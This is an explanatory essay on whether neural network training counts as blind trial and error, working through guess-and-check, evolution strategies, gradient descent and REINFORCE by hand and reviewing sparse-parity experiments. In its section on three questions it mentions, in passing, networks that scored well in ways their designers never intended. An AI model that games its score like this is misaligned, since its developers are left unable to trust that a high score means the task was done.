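# Blind search in neural network training, and whether the trained network understands what it does

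## How networks are trained, and what "blind" means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure called training changes these numbers repeatedly to improve the network's score on some task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies how to do the task, yet trained networks can translate, write software and prove theorems. Many people describe training as blind trial and error, and some conclude that the resulting networks cannot understand what they do. Whether that description is right is a separate question from whether the conclusion would follow from it.

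### Weights, scores and the training loop

*Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a very small network with ten weights that takes in three numbers and puts out two. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. It does this twice, with different weights, to get two sums, and replaces any negative sum with zero. The second layer repeats the operation on the two results, using the remaining four weights. With inputs 1, 0 and 2 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the first sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. Changing the third weight to −0.5 makes the sum −0.5, so the second layer receives 0 instead of 1.

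A setting of the ten weights therefore fixes one function from inputs to outputs. Large networks work the same way with far more numbers. A photograph goes in as a list of pixel values, and the output can be a list of a thousand probabilities, one for each possible label. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a set of lessons for general readers, compares the weights of a language model to hundreds of billions of dials on a very big machine. No person sets the dials. They start in random positions, and the model at first outputs gibberish.

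To improve a network's output, training needs a score, which is either a loss to be lowered or a reward to be raised. For a labelling task, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. For a game, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat.

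Training a network means repeatedly running it on some examples, computing the score, and changing the weights. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the change. Guess and check draws complete weight settings at random until one meets the criterion. Evolution strategies score many small random changes (perturbations) to one network's weights, then move the weights by the score-weighted average of those perturbations. Gradient descent, the standard method, uses calculus to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest locally, then changes all the weights at once in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step.

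The training loop scores a network only on the training data, but the people who build networks want good answers on new data. A program that stored every training photograph beside its label would have a perfect score but could not label a new photograph. Researchers therefore hold back some examples from training and measure performance on those. Many weight settings can fit the same training data, some close to memorisation and some not, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the training loss alone. How well a network does on new data depends on which of these settings the search happens to reach.

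### Pretraining and training by reward

Language models go through at least two kinds of training. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which most people would complete with "lamb". Predicting the next word can also answer questions. If the text asks for the name of the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*, a good prediction of the next words is her name. No one has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the next word.

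Later training uses reward. The model writes a whole answer, which gets a score from human raters, a second network that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The phrase "trial and error" fits reward training more literally than it fits pretraining. During pretraining the model does not have to try anything out, because the text supplies the right word and the loss depends on the probability the model gave it. During reward training the model does make attempts, partly at random, and their scores determine how its weights change. But these attempts are answers, whereas people commonly imagine training as trying out different weight settings.

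### Why nobody writes the strategy in

Cotra points out that in ordinary programming, a person who wants a computer to play noughts and crosses must specify what to do in each position, and so must understand the game in some detail. In machine learning, the person needs only a template for the form of a solution and a way to score candidates, so a weak player can set up a search that finds a program that plays well.

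The loss measures how good an output is but doesn't specify how the network should produce it. To add 17 and 25, a network might carry digits as schoolchildren do, look up a stored answer, or use a method no person has ever used. If all three methods give 42 the same probability, they have the same loss. Gradient descent does work back through the network's internals to find how each weight affects the loss, but this calculation produces only a small change for each weight, not a description of a method.

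People still shape the result by choosing the network's layout, the data and the score. The training text may well include a textbook chapter on carrying digits, but the loss measures only how well the network predicts the chapter's text. Some developers also reward the steps a model writes down on the way to an answer, but those steps are outputs too. Researchers have to discover the network's strategy afterwards, meaning the method it actually uses to produce its answers, regardless of what it or its makers say about it.

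### "Try many settings and keep what scores well"

In a written statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described training as quintillions or more of "small random adjustments to the parameters" that improve performance on vast data sets. People often shorten this popular description to the idea that the computer tries many settings and keeps what scores well.

Cotra also calls machine learning a trial-and-error search, but distinguishes the simplest local search from SGD, a distinction Russell's sentence omits. The former generates some perturbations at random, tests them all and keeps the best. With billions of weights this becomes impractical, because a feasible sample covers almost none of the possible directions. SGD instead calculates the most helpful small change, although the starting weights and the choice of examples are random. The popular description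 therefore needs to be tested for each method, by checking whether the procedure tries many settings, uses the score to choose among them and discards the rest.

Blind search is much faster when it can keep partial successes. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with an example that Richard Dawkins made famous, in which a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, has to spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take an expected 26²³ seconds, or about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays fixed once it turns up, the wait is about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. This only works if a partly correct answer can be recognized. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, describes a thief with a stolen bank card who can't tell whether a wrong PIN is close to the right one, and so can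 only work through the 10,000 possibilities.

### Campbell's account

Discussions of blind search usually draw their theory from a 1960 article by the psychologist Donald Campbell on "blind variation and selective retention". He restated its core in his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). Campbell wanted one model for natural selection, animal learning and scientific discovery. The model requires a source of variation, a consistent process of selection, and a means of preserving and reproducing what was selected.

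His argument for blindness is almost purely logical. A step that could have been derived from what was already known is no real gain in knowledge, so real gains must come from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". The explorations that succeed start out as blind as those that fail, and the environment determines which succeed.

Campbell knew that much learning does not look like blind trial and error. A sighted animal, for example, can find a door without bumping into every wall. Campbell called processes like vision shortcuts. He claimed that blind variation and selection originally produced the wisdom these shortcuts contain, and that the shortcuts still involve blind variation and selection at some level of their operation. Gradient descent looks like a shortcut of this kind, but the second claim is harder to apply to it, because one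 has to say where in the calculation the blind variation is.

Writers disagree about where, if anywhere, blind variation occurs in gradient descent. Cziko, who is otherwise sympathetic to Campbell, denies that the method ordinarily involves any. He classes it as "instructionist", like cutting a key from the marks that a lock leaves on a blank. The environment shapes the result directly, with no variants generated first. In his view, blind variation returns only when the network gets stuck and someone restarts it from new random weights. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) places the variation inside a single network. On its account, a network with more weights than it needs contains many weight patterns, and gradient descent amplifies those that reduce error and diminishes the others.

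### Three senses of "blind"

Part of the disagreement is over what "blind" means. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, never required variations to be random, and later tried to replace the word with "unjustified". Three senses of "blind" matter for training networks, and a method can be blind in one sense but not another.

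In the first sense, which biologists use, variation is blind if the score does not guide it. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, says a mutation is undirected unless it is more likely to occur *because* it would be advantageous. Undirected mutations need not be equally likely. Some stretches of a genome mutate faster than others, and ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate, but neither makes a mutation more likely because it is useful. A random perturbation of a network's weights, drawn before anyone scores it, is blind in this sense, but a gradient step is not, because the loss determines its direction.

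Arthur runs into this problem. He counts SGD as a form of cumulative selection because the weights vary, settings near an optimum change more slowly, and each setting resembles the one before. He concedes that the gradient biases the variation, but replies that selective breeding is biased too. The comparison seems weak, because a breeder picks among animals that chance has produced, whereas gradient descent computes the new variant from the score.

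The last sentence above came out garbled. It should read, "The comparison is weak because a breeder picks among animals that chance has produced, whereas gradient descent computes the new variant from the score."

In the second sense, a search is blind if it does not look ahead. This is closest to Campbell's own phrase about foresight. Simonton treats this blindness as a quantity, so that a variation is blind to the extent that its maker does not know beforehand how useful it will be. Gradient descent is largely blind in this sense. It uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, on the current batch, and has no information about where a thousand more steps will lead or how the network will do on new data. Kronfeldner warns that this sense covers every process short of complete foresight, so calling a search blind in this way rules out very little.

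In the third sense, a search is blind if the procedure contains no representation of the task. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that information. The same few lines of gradient descent code can train a network to translate or to play Go. The data and the score carry information about the task, but the update rule uses them only to produce a number to lower.

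The sense of "blind" needs to be stated each time, as current work shows. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) applies Campbell's terms to AI systems that propose research ideas. In that paper, "blind" means that the language model gets little information about the task while it generates proposals, because with more detail it tends to propose familiar mechanisms. A selection step that has learned from earlier outcomes then picks which proposals to put through a resource-intensive test. The language model is already trained, though, and may represent a great deal about the subject.

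### Three questions

The evidence on whether the search understands what it does is mostly theoretical, because the update rules are short and anyone can read what they compute. Experiments that compare gradient descent with random search also show how much of the result depends on using the gradient to guide the search.

Whether training is blind does not settle whether the trained network understands its task. Natural selection does not represent the problems it solves, yet it has produced biological circuits that do represent their environment. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) gives these internal models a central role. People disagree about what "understanding" means, and representation is the part of it that researchers can most readily test. Performance on new data is relevant evidence, as are cases in which a network scored well in a way its designers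 never intended. Examining the network's internal workings gives more direct evidence, because it can show which internal states carry information and whether changing them changes the answer. Mathematical results can add evidence by showing that success on a task would be impossible without a model of it. Philosophers disagree about how much a blind origin counts against understanding, and Daniel Dennett's "competence without comprehension" is the best-known phrase from that debate.

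A network could represent arithmetic well without understanding itself well enough to represent how it does arithmetic, just as people ride bicycles without being able to say how they balance. The obvious evidence of self-understanding is self-report, meaning what a model says about its own workings or behaviour, but self-report is easy to misread. A language model that explains how it carried the one may be repeating a textbook. Researchers can check the explanation against an analysis of the network's internal computation. They can also test whether the model has privileged access, which is knowledge of its internal states that nobody could get from the input or the behaviour alone. If a second model, given only the first one's past answers, predicts the first one's behaviour equally well, an accurate self-report is not evidence of privileged access.

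## Theory: what guessing, evolution strategies and gradient descent each compute

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ + 1)²

The lowest point is (3, −1), where the loss is zero. Training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. Real networks have far more weights and far less regular losses, but this example is simple enough to work through four search procedures by hand and see how each uses the loss.

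### Guess and check

Guess and check has the simplest rule:

draw w at random; if L(w) ≤ c, stop; otherwise draw again

Suppose each weight can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, and the search stops at a loss of 0.05 or less. The settings that qualify form a disc around (3, −1) with a radius of √0.05, or about 0.22. The disc has an area of 0.157 and the square has an area of 100, so each guess has a 0.16% chance of success. On average the search takes about 640 guesses.

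These odds fall sharply as weights are added. With ten weights and a loss of the same form, good settings fill about 8 parts in 10¹⁷ of the space. A computer that checked a billion settings a second would need about five months on average to find one. With twenty weights, it would need more than 10¹⁸ years. These figures depend on the shape of this loss. Guessing does better if good settings fill a larger share of the space in a real network, and only experiments can determine that share.

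After a failed guess, the procedure draws again from the same range with the same odds, whether the loss was 0.06 or 80. Unlike the cash machine in Cziko's example, the loss gives a hint about how close the guess came, but guess and check uses it only for a yes-or-no test.

### Keeping a mutation if it helps

The engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a scheme with one parent and one offspring. It keeps a single network and changes it slightly at random:

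draw ε at random; if L(w + σε) ≤ L(w), replace w with w + σε; otherwise leave w alone

ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the mutation. From (0, 0), the mutation (0.5, 0.5) gives a loss of 6.25 + 2.25 = 8.5, so the procedure keeps it, even though it moves w₂ the wrong way. The mutation (−0.5, 0.5) gives 14.5, so the procedure rejects it. The next mutation starts from the improved weights, so partial successes accumulate, as in Dawkins's lock example.

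Mutations work best at an intermediate size. About half of all directions lead downhill, so very small mutations succeed nearly half the time but gain little. Large ones usually overshoot. According to *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), Rechenberg calculated that on a sum-of-squares loss like this one, progress is fastest when about one mutation in five succeeds. His one-fifth rule therefore enlarges the mutations when more than a fifth succeed and shrinks them when fewer do. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) describes a simple version in which each success raises the logarithm of σ by a fixed amount and each failure lowers it by a quarter of that amount, so one success and four failures cancel out.

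*Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) recounts that two other groups arrived at the same scheme independently. It also shows single runs on a sum-of-squares loss in which the distance to the minimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per trial. The scores influence each mutation's starting point and size, but never its direction.

### Evolution strategies

Rechenberg called his scheme an evolution strategy too, but the method that now goes by the initials ES works differently. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, gave the version that most later work builds on. Written for a loss instead of a reward, one step with n perturbations is

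w ← w − α × (1/nσ) × Σ L(w + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where α is the step size and the sum runs over all n perturbations. Each perturbation counts in proportion to its loss. With σ = 0.5 and the four perturbations (±0.5, ±0.5), the worked example gives:

| Perturbation (σε) | Loss | Loss × ε |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 8.5 | (8.5, 8.5) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 6.5 | (6.5, −6.5) |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 14.5 | (−14.5, 14.5) |
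| (−0.5, −0.5) | 12.5 | (−12.5, −12.5) |

The last column adds up to (−12, 4). Dividing by nσ = 2 gives the uphill direction, (−6, 2), so downhill is (6, −2). With α = 0.1, the weights move to (0.6, −0.2), where the loss is 5.76 + 0.64 = 6.4, slightly better than the best of the four perturbed networks. ES had not scored this new setting, and it keeps none of the settings it did score.

The answer is exact here only because the loss is a sum of squares and the four perturbations balance. With fewer perturbations, the estimate is rougher. If ES had used only (0.5, 0.5) and its mirror image (−0.5, −0.5), the same formula would have given (4, 4) as the downhill direction, and the other pair alone would have given (8, −8). Each pair measures the slope only along its own line, and the average of the two estimates is (6, −2).

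Salimans and colleagues point out that ES generally measures finite differences in random directions. It estimates the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over nearby parameter settings. It also needs some perturbations to do better than others. On some Atari games, most perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, and ES made little progress until the researchers changed how the networks normalised their inputs.

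The number of weights also matters, because testing one random direction reveals little about the slope in a space of many dimensions. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work of Yurii Nesterov, who helped to establish how many more evaluations are needed when the gradient is unknown. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses with n weights, and over a wide range of target accuracies, even the best possible methods that use only loss values need about n times as many evaluations as the best gradient methods.

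The bound describes the worst case, and neural network losses are not bowl-shaped. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. For example, duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. With 1,440 processors, they took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Researchers have since applied ES to language models. In *EA4LLM*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied it to models with up to 32 billion weights.

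### Gradient descent

The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and gradient descent follows the rule

w ← w − α∇L(w)

In the worked example, the derivatives are 2(w₁ − 3) and 2(w₂ + 1), which are −6 and 2 at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.6, −0.2), where the loss is 6.4. It does this without comparing any candidates, whereas ES reached the same point after scoring four perturbed networks.

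Each further step of this size multiplies the loss by 0.64, so twelve steps bring it from 10 to below 0.05. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of weights. With ten weights and a loss of the same form that also starts at 10, reaching that level still takes twelve steps, while guessing would take about 10¹⁶ attempts.

The rule also includes no check that the step helped. With a step size of 1.1, the weights move past the minimum to (6.6, −2.2), where the loss is 14.4. Rechenberg's scheme would reject that move, but plain gradient descent takes it and reaches a still higher loss at the next step. So "keep what scores well" and "try many settings" are both poor descriptions of gradient descent.

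Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from randomly chosen examples. Suppose the training data consist of two examples, one with the loss (w₁ − 4)² + (w₂ + 1)² and the other with (w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ + 1)². Their average is the original loss plus 1. At (0, 0) their gradients are (−8, 2) and (−4, 2), which average to (−6, 2). SGD uses one of the two at random, so its step in w₁ is either longer or shorter than the average gradient would give, while its step in w₂ is the same. This noise comes from the difference between the examples' gradients, and SGD adds no random changes to the weights directly.

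### How backpropagation gets every derivative at once

A person can work out the derivatives for two weights by hand. With a billion weights, the obvious method is to nudge each weight in turn and measure the change in the loss, which takes a billion and one evaluations of the network. If each evaluation took a tenth of a second, computing a single gradient would take about three years.

Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the loss and reusing what it has already computed. Cotra's ten-weight network first multiplied the inputs 1, 0 and 2 by the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and added the results to get 1. Suppose backpropagation has already worked back to this sum and found that a small increase in it raises the loss by four times as much. The derivatives for the three weights are then 4 × 1 = 4, 4 × 0 = 0 and 4 × 2 = 8. Each derivative takes only one multiplication because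 all three weights affect the loss only through this sum. The same method works for every earlier layer, and the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic per connection as the forward pass.

The total is therefore a small multiple of the computation for one evaluation, however many weights there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation, the "cheap gradient principle", to Philip Wolfe in 1982. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020) gives an upper limit of 4 for the multiple, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often 4 or 5. For the billion-weight network above, computing the gradient therefore takes about half a second instead of three years. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that a gradient provides more information than an evaluation of the loss, n numbers instead of one, for the same order of computation.

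Backpropagation saves time but uses more memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that in the worst case the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. ES avoids this storage because it needs no backward pass, which is one reason for the interest in it.

Derivatives also describe only the effects of very small changes. When Cotra changed the third weight to −0.5, the first sum became −0.5 and the network replaced it with zero. Small changes to those three weights then have no effect on the output, so all three derivatives are zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weights on that example. A larger change might greatly improve the answer, but the gradient doesn't show this. Second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change, can give information about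 larger changes, but there are n² of them. Calculating them all takes about n times as much computation as the gradient, by the estimates that Gasnikov and colleagues report.

### Reinforcement learning tries out answers

Backpropagation requires every step from the weights to the score to be a known, differentiable operation. It can't be used from end to end when the score depends on a game's rules, a physical robot or a human rater's verdict. Reinforcement learning avoids differentiating through these by randomly sampling the model's outputs and using each output's score to scale a gradient step.

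The basic rule is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992:

w ← w + α × R × ∇log p(answer)

R is the reward for the model's answer, and p(answer) is the probability the model assigned to it. Backpropagation can compute the last factor because the network itself produces the probability, while the reward enters only as a number.

Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25, and answers either 42 or 32, which is the sum without the carry. A single weight w sets the probability of 42 to 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so at w = 0 both answers have probability one half. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the answer 42 and −0.5 for 32. Let the reward be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the step size be 1. If the model answers 42, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of 42 rises to 62%. If it answers 32, w doesn't change. The average change in w is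 0.25, which equals the slope of the expected reward.

Practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. Here the average is 0.5, so a correct answer counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −0.5. Now w rises by 0.25 after either answer, because making the wrong answer less likely has the same effect as making the right one more likely. The average change in w is the same as before, but the change no longer depends on which answer was sampled.

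This procedure tries out different answers. It never compares w = 0.5 with w = −0.5 and keeps the better one. Salimans and colleagues explain that REINFORCE and related methods add noise to the actions, whereas ES adds it to the weights. When a task takes many actions, the noise in the REINFORCE estimate grows almost in proportion to their number, because it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward. The noise in the ES estimate does not grow in this way, because each perturbed network stays the same for the whole attempt.

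The model's trials also become less random as training goes on. Once rewards have raised the probability of 42, the model produces 42 more often *because* 42 scored well, which meets Kronfeldner's test for variation that is not blind. ES perturbations, by contrast, remain equally likely to point in any direction throughout training.

### Where people still select among networks

People do try many settings and keep the best, but mostly outside the training run. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the step size and the number of layers. The usual method is to train several networks with different values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. In the worked example, step sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 give losses of 9.6, 6.4, 0 and 14.4 after one step, so 0.5 is best. Liu and colleagues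 compared populations of 20, 30 and 40 perturbations for their own method and, weighing results against time, mostly used 30.

Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and may release an earlier one instead of the last. Research as a whole works by variation and selection. Laboratories try new layouts and training methods, other laboratories copy the ones that work, and most of the rest disappear. Sometimes the selection is automatic. In 2023, a computer search through candidate update rules produced Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum", which competes with the standard rules.

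This outer selection has a large effect on which networks exist, but it can put very little detail into the weights. Choosing the best of 1,000 trained networks supplies at most ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A single gradient supplies a number for every weight, and a training run computes many gradients. The candidates are also seldom blind guesses, because researchers choose them based on what has scored well before.

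### Is gradient descent like natural selection?

Gradient descent and natural selection both improve something in small steps without a plan. Comparisons between them usually rest on this loose resemblance, but several researchers have tried to express it mathematically.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that keep-if-better mutation becomes gradient descent plus noise when the mutations are very small. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the rule rejects the half that point uphill. The sideways parts of the other half cancel on average, leaving a drift straight downhill of σ/√(2π) per trial, or about 0.4σ. At the start of the worked example, with σ = 0.1, this drift lowers the loss by about 0.25 per trial.

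The drift is the same size on steep slopes as on gentle ones, whereas an ordinary gradient step is longer where the slope is steeper. Whitelam and colleagues get the ordinary form by also accepting harmful mutations with probability e^(−βΔL), where ΔL is the increase in loss and β sets how strict the selection is. The average movement is then −(βσ²/2)∇L, which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. They tested the version that rejects all harmful mutations on a network with 90 weights learning a sine curve. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the mutating networks followed the matching form of gradient descent.

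A single run resembles gradient descent much less. By their formulas, the random movement per trial is about σ√(N/2) for N weights. With a million weights, that is about 1,800 times the downhill drift. The random part largely cancels while the drift adds up, but only over very many trials.

Populations lead to the same place by another route. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that biologists use to describe change in a population's average. When only selection is acting, it says that

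change in the average = variance × slope of relative fitness

where the slope belongs to the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. Treat the four perturbed networks in the ES table as organisms, and let each leave offspring in proportion to 20 minus its loss, so in the ratio 11.5 : 13.5 : 5.5 : 7.5. The average weights of the next generation are (0.158, −0.053). From (0, 0), that is exactly the downhill direction (6, −2). In a population with very little spread, the best-fit slope becomes the gradient.

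Frank fits Newton's method, Bayesian updating and Adam, a widely used refinement of SGD, into the same equation. The equation covers all of these because it is a way of dividing any change into parts, so it cannot show that SGD works by selection. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's scheme classifies algorithms without identifying which evolutionary process would produce them. He also rejects the proof by Whitelam and colleagues as a model of biology, because its acceptance rule comes from physics. He has a higher opinion of *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, which derives a similar limit from a population genetics model, though that model yields only basic SGD.

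Grimmer's own derivation starts with asexual organisms whose genes are a list of continuous numbers and whose mutations are random with respect to fitness. A tight cluster of such organisms moves, on average, by its variance times the gradient of log-fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. A group of identical clones does not move, because selection has no differences to act on. Mutation adds variance in every generation, which makes the steps longer. To keep the cluster tight enough for the math to hold, Grimmer follows only a random part of it at each step. This adds noise of a specific size, which Grimmer identifies with genetic drift. Standard SGD lacks this noise, but with it added, SGD faithfully simulates evolution. Adam also needs a change to one of its terms.

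These results all assume that fitness depends only on the genes and does not change as competitors change. They also assume a fixed number of genes, each a continuous number, and small mutations that favour no direction. Finally, they assume either a single line of descent or a population close enough together to act as one. Real organisms violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Even where the assumptions hold, the agreement is less surprising than it looks. If mutations favour no direction and are too small for the curvature of the loss to matter, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so any sensible selection rule must produce drift along it. The proofs establish the direction of the average movement, but much less about its speed, its noise or the behaviour of the population as a whole.

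Mutation changes all weights independently, while SGD's noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients, and in the two-example case above it never changed w₂. The methods differ more in diversity. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² for a single weight w has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1. Gradient descent started at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. A population started at 0 spreads out by mutation and splits into two groups, one at each minimum, so its average stays at 0 even though no member remains there. Evolution produces new species in roughly this way, but a training run with a single network cannot split.

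The most important difference between evolution and backpropagation is how they find the direction of improvement. In evolution, the slope exists only as differences in how many offspring the variants leave, so organisms with harmful variants have to be born before selection can act. Backpropagation calculates the slope from the inner workings of one network, without producing any variants, which makes it practical for networks with billions of weights, where testing variants would be hopeless.

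Another objection is that the comparison pairs evolution with the wrong part of machine learning. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) points out that evolution shaped the brain's layout and learning rules, whereas in machine learning people choose the layout and gradient descent is the learning rule. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to the learning an animal does in its lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the outer search over layouts and hyperparameters. One commenter suggests a simpler comparison, with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for longer when conditions are improving and otherwise tumbles into a new random direction. The bacterium climbs a gradient by trying directions, so its method is more like Rechenberg's scheme than like backpropagation.

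The objection about levels seems right when applied to conclusions about brains drawn from training runs, or about training runs drawn from brains. The proofs are sound on the narrower question of whether selection can follow a gradient. They show that blind mutations can add up to directed movement, but not that gradient descent contains blind mutations.

### Which procedures are blind, and in what sense

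The procedures differ in what they vary at random and in what they do with the score.

| Procedure | What varies at random | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Complete weight settings | Deciding when to stop |
| Keep-if-better mutation | One perturbation per trial | Keeping or rejecting it |
| ES | Many perturbations per step | Weighting them in an average |
| Gradient descent | Starting weights and choice of examples | Calculating the step |
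| REINFORCE | The model's answers | Scaling a calculated step |

If "blind" means that the score does not steer the variation, guess and check is blind throughout. Keep-if-better mutation and ES choose the direction of each perturbation blindly, but earlier scores have moved the point being perturbed. The weight update in ES is not blind, because the scores determine how the perturbations are averaged. The term barely applies to gradient descent, which has hardly any variation. REINFORCE samples answers almost blindly at first, then less so as rewards change their probabilities.

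If "blind" means not looking ahead, all five methods are blind. Guess-and-check and keep-if-better mutation can evaluate a setting only by trying it, and the other three use only information about the slope at or near the current weights.

All five procedures are also blind in the sense that they contain no representation of the task. Gradient descent is a slightly special case because backpropagation uses the network's internal values. If some of those values come to represent the task, they affect the size and direction of the next step. But backpropagation multiplies them in the same way whether or not they represent anything, so any such representation belongs to the network being trained rather than to the training procedure.

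## Controlled tests on small networks: gradient descent against random search

Measuring how much the gradient helps takes experiments, because the update rules show only what each procedure computes from the loss. Researchers have run two kinds, on networks small enough for random search to compete. The first uses a task in which a nearly right guess scores no better than any other wrong guess, and tests whether gradient descent solves it by luck. The second compares trained networks with networks whose random weights fit the same training examples, to find out why trained networks do well on new data.

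### A task with no credit for a near miss

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a list of n bits, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner gets many labelled inputs but is not told which k bits determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of bits, such as the 4th, 17th and 31st.

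Suppose a learner guesses the 4th, 17th and 20th bits, two of which are right. Its prediction matches the label whenever the 20th bit equals the 31st, which for random bits happens half the time. A guess with no correct bits also matches half the time, so all 19,599 wrong sets score the same. Unlike with Dawkins's lock, a learner can't tell from the score that a guess is partly correct, so a learner that relies on the score is like Cziko's thief with the bank card.

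Twenty random examples are usually enough to determine the right set. Each wrong set matches a random example with probability one half, so the expected number of wrong sets that fit all 20 is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. Eliminating unknowns finds the right set quickly from a little over 50 examples, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 when the bits are written as 0 and 1. However, elimination breaks down if some labels are wrong, and gradient descent does not work this way.

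### The statistical-query limit

In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Kearns described a class of learning algorithms that use only averages over the data, not individual examples. Each request for an average is called a statistical query, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because a gradient is an average over examples and a batch gives only an estimate of it.

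A query can be any function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1. Its average helps identify a candidate set only if the query correlates with that set's parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a query's correlations with them add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation larger than τ. For the others, the answer may be the same as for random labels.

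With a tolerance of τ = 0.1, each query tests at most 100 of the 19,600 candidate sets, so the learner may need 196 queries. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the total work stays close to the number of candidate sets. Barak and colleagues explain that, in general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least a constant times nᵏ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this happens because averages can miss constraints contained in the individual examples.

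The limit does not cover every use of gradient descent. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), which proves a similar limit for a function from number theory, notes that SGD with one example per batch falls outside Kearns's model. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed a network on which SGD can learn any parity, but its layout and starting weights make it carry out something like the elimination method, and no one would build such a network for ordinary use.

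### Evidence against "stumbling in the dark"

Ordinary networks learn small sparse parities. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with parities that depended on two, three or four of those bits and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one step size gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. In nearly all configurations, accuracy stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose abruptly.

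Experiments by Barak and colleagues contradict the idea that SGD wanders among weight settings until it happens on the right bits. Such a curve can give that impression, which they call "stumbling in the dark", but the experiments count against it in several ways. First, the run time depends on k. The probability that a random starting network is close to the solution shrinks exponentially in n, so a blind search over weights would need exponentially many trials even for two hidden bits. SGD's number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k, although nothing in the networks favoured small sets. This alone doesn't rule out random search, because a random search through sets of exactly k bits would scale in much the same way.

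The distribution of run times is harder to explain by luck. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first draw than on any later one. If a million runs each drew from 19,600 sets at random, about 51 would succeed on the first draw, and about 67,000 would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues did a million training runs, and none finished much faster than the median.

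Restarting training from the same initial weights with different random examples gave similar loss curves and finishing times, so most of the variation between runs came from the starting weights rather than from chance events during training. If each neuron searched at random, independently of the others, doubling the number of neurons would roughly halve the finishing time. On a 40-bit task with three hidden bits, however, finishing times levelled off in wide networks.

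### How the gradient reveals the hidden bits

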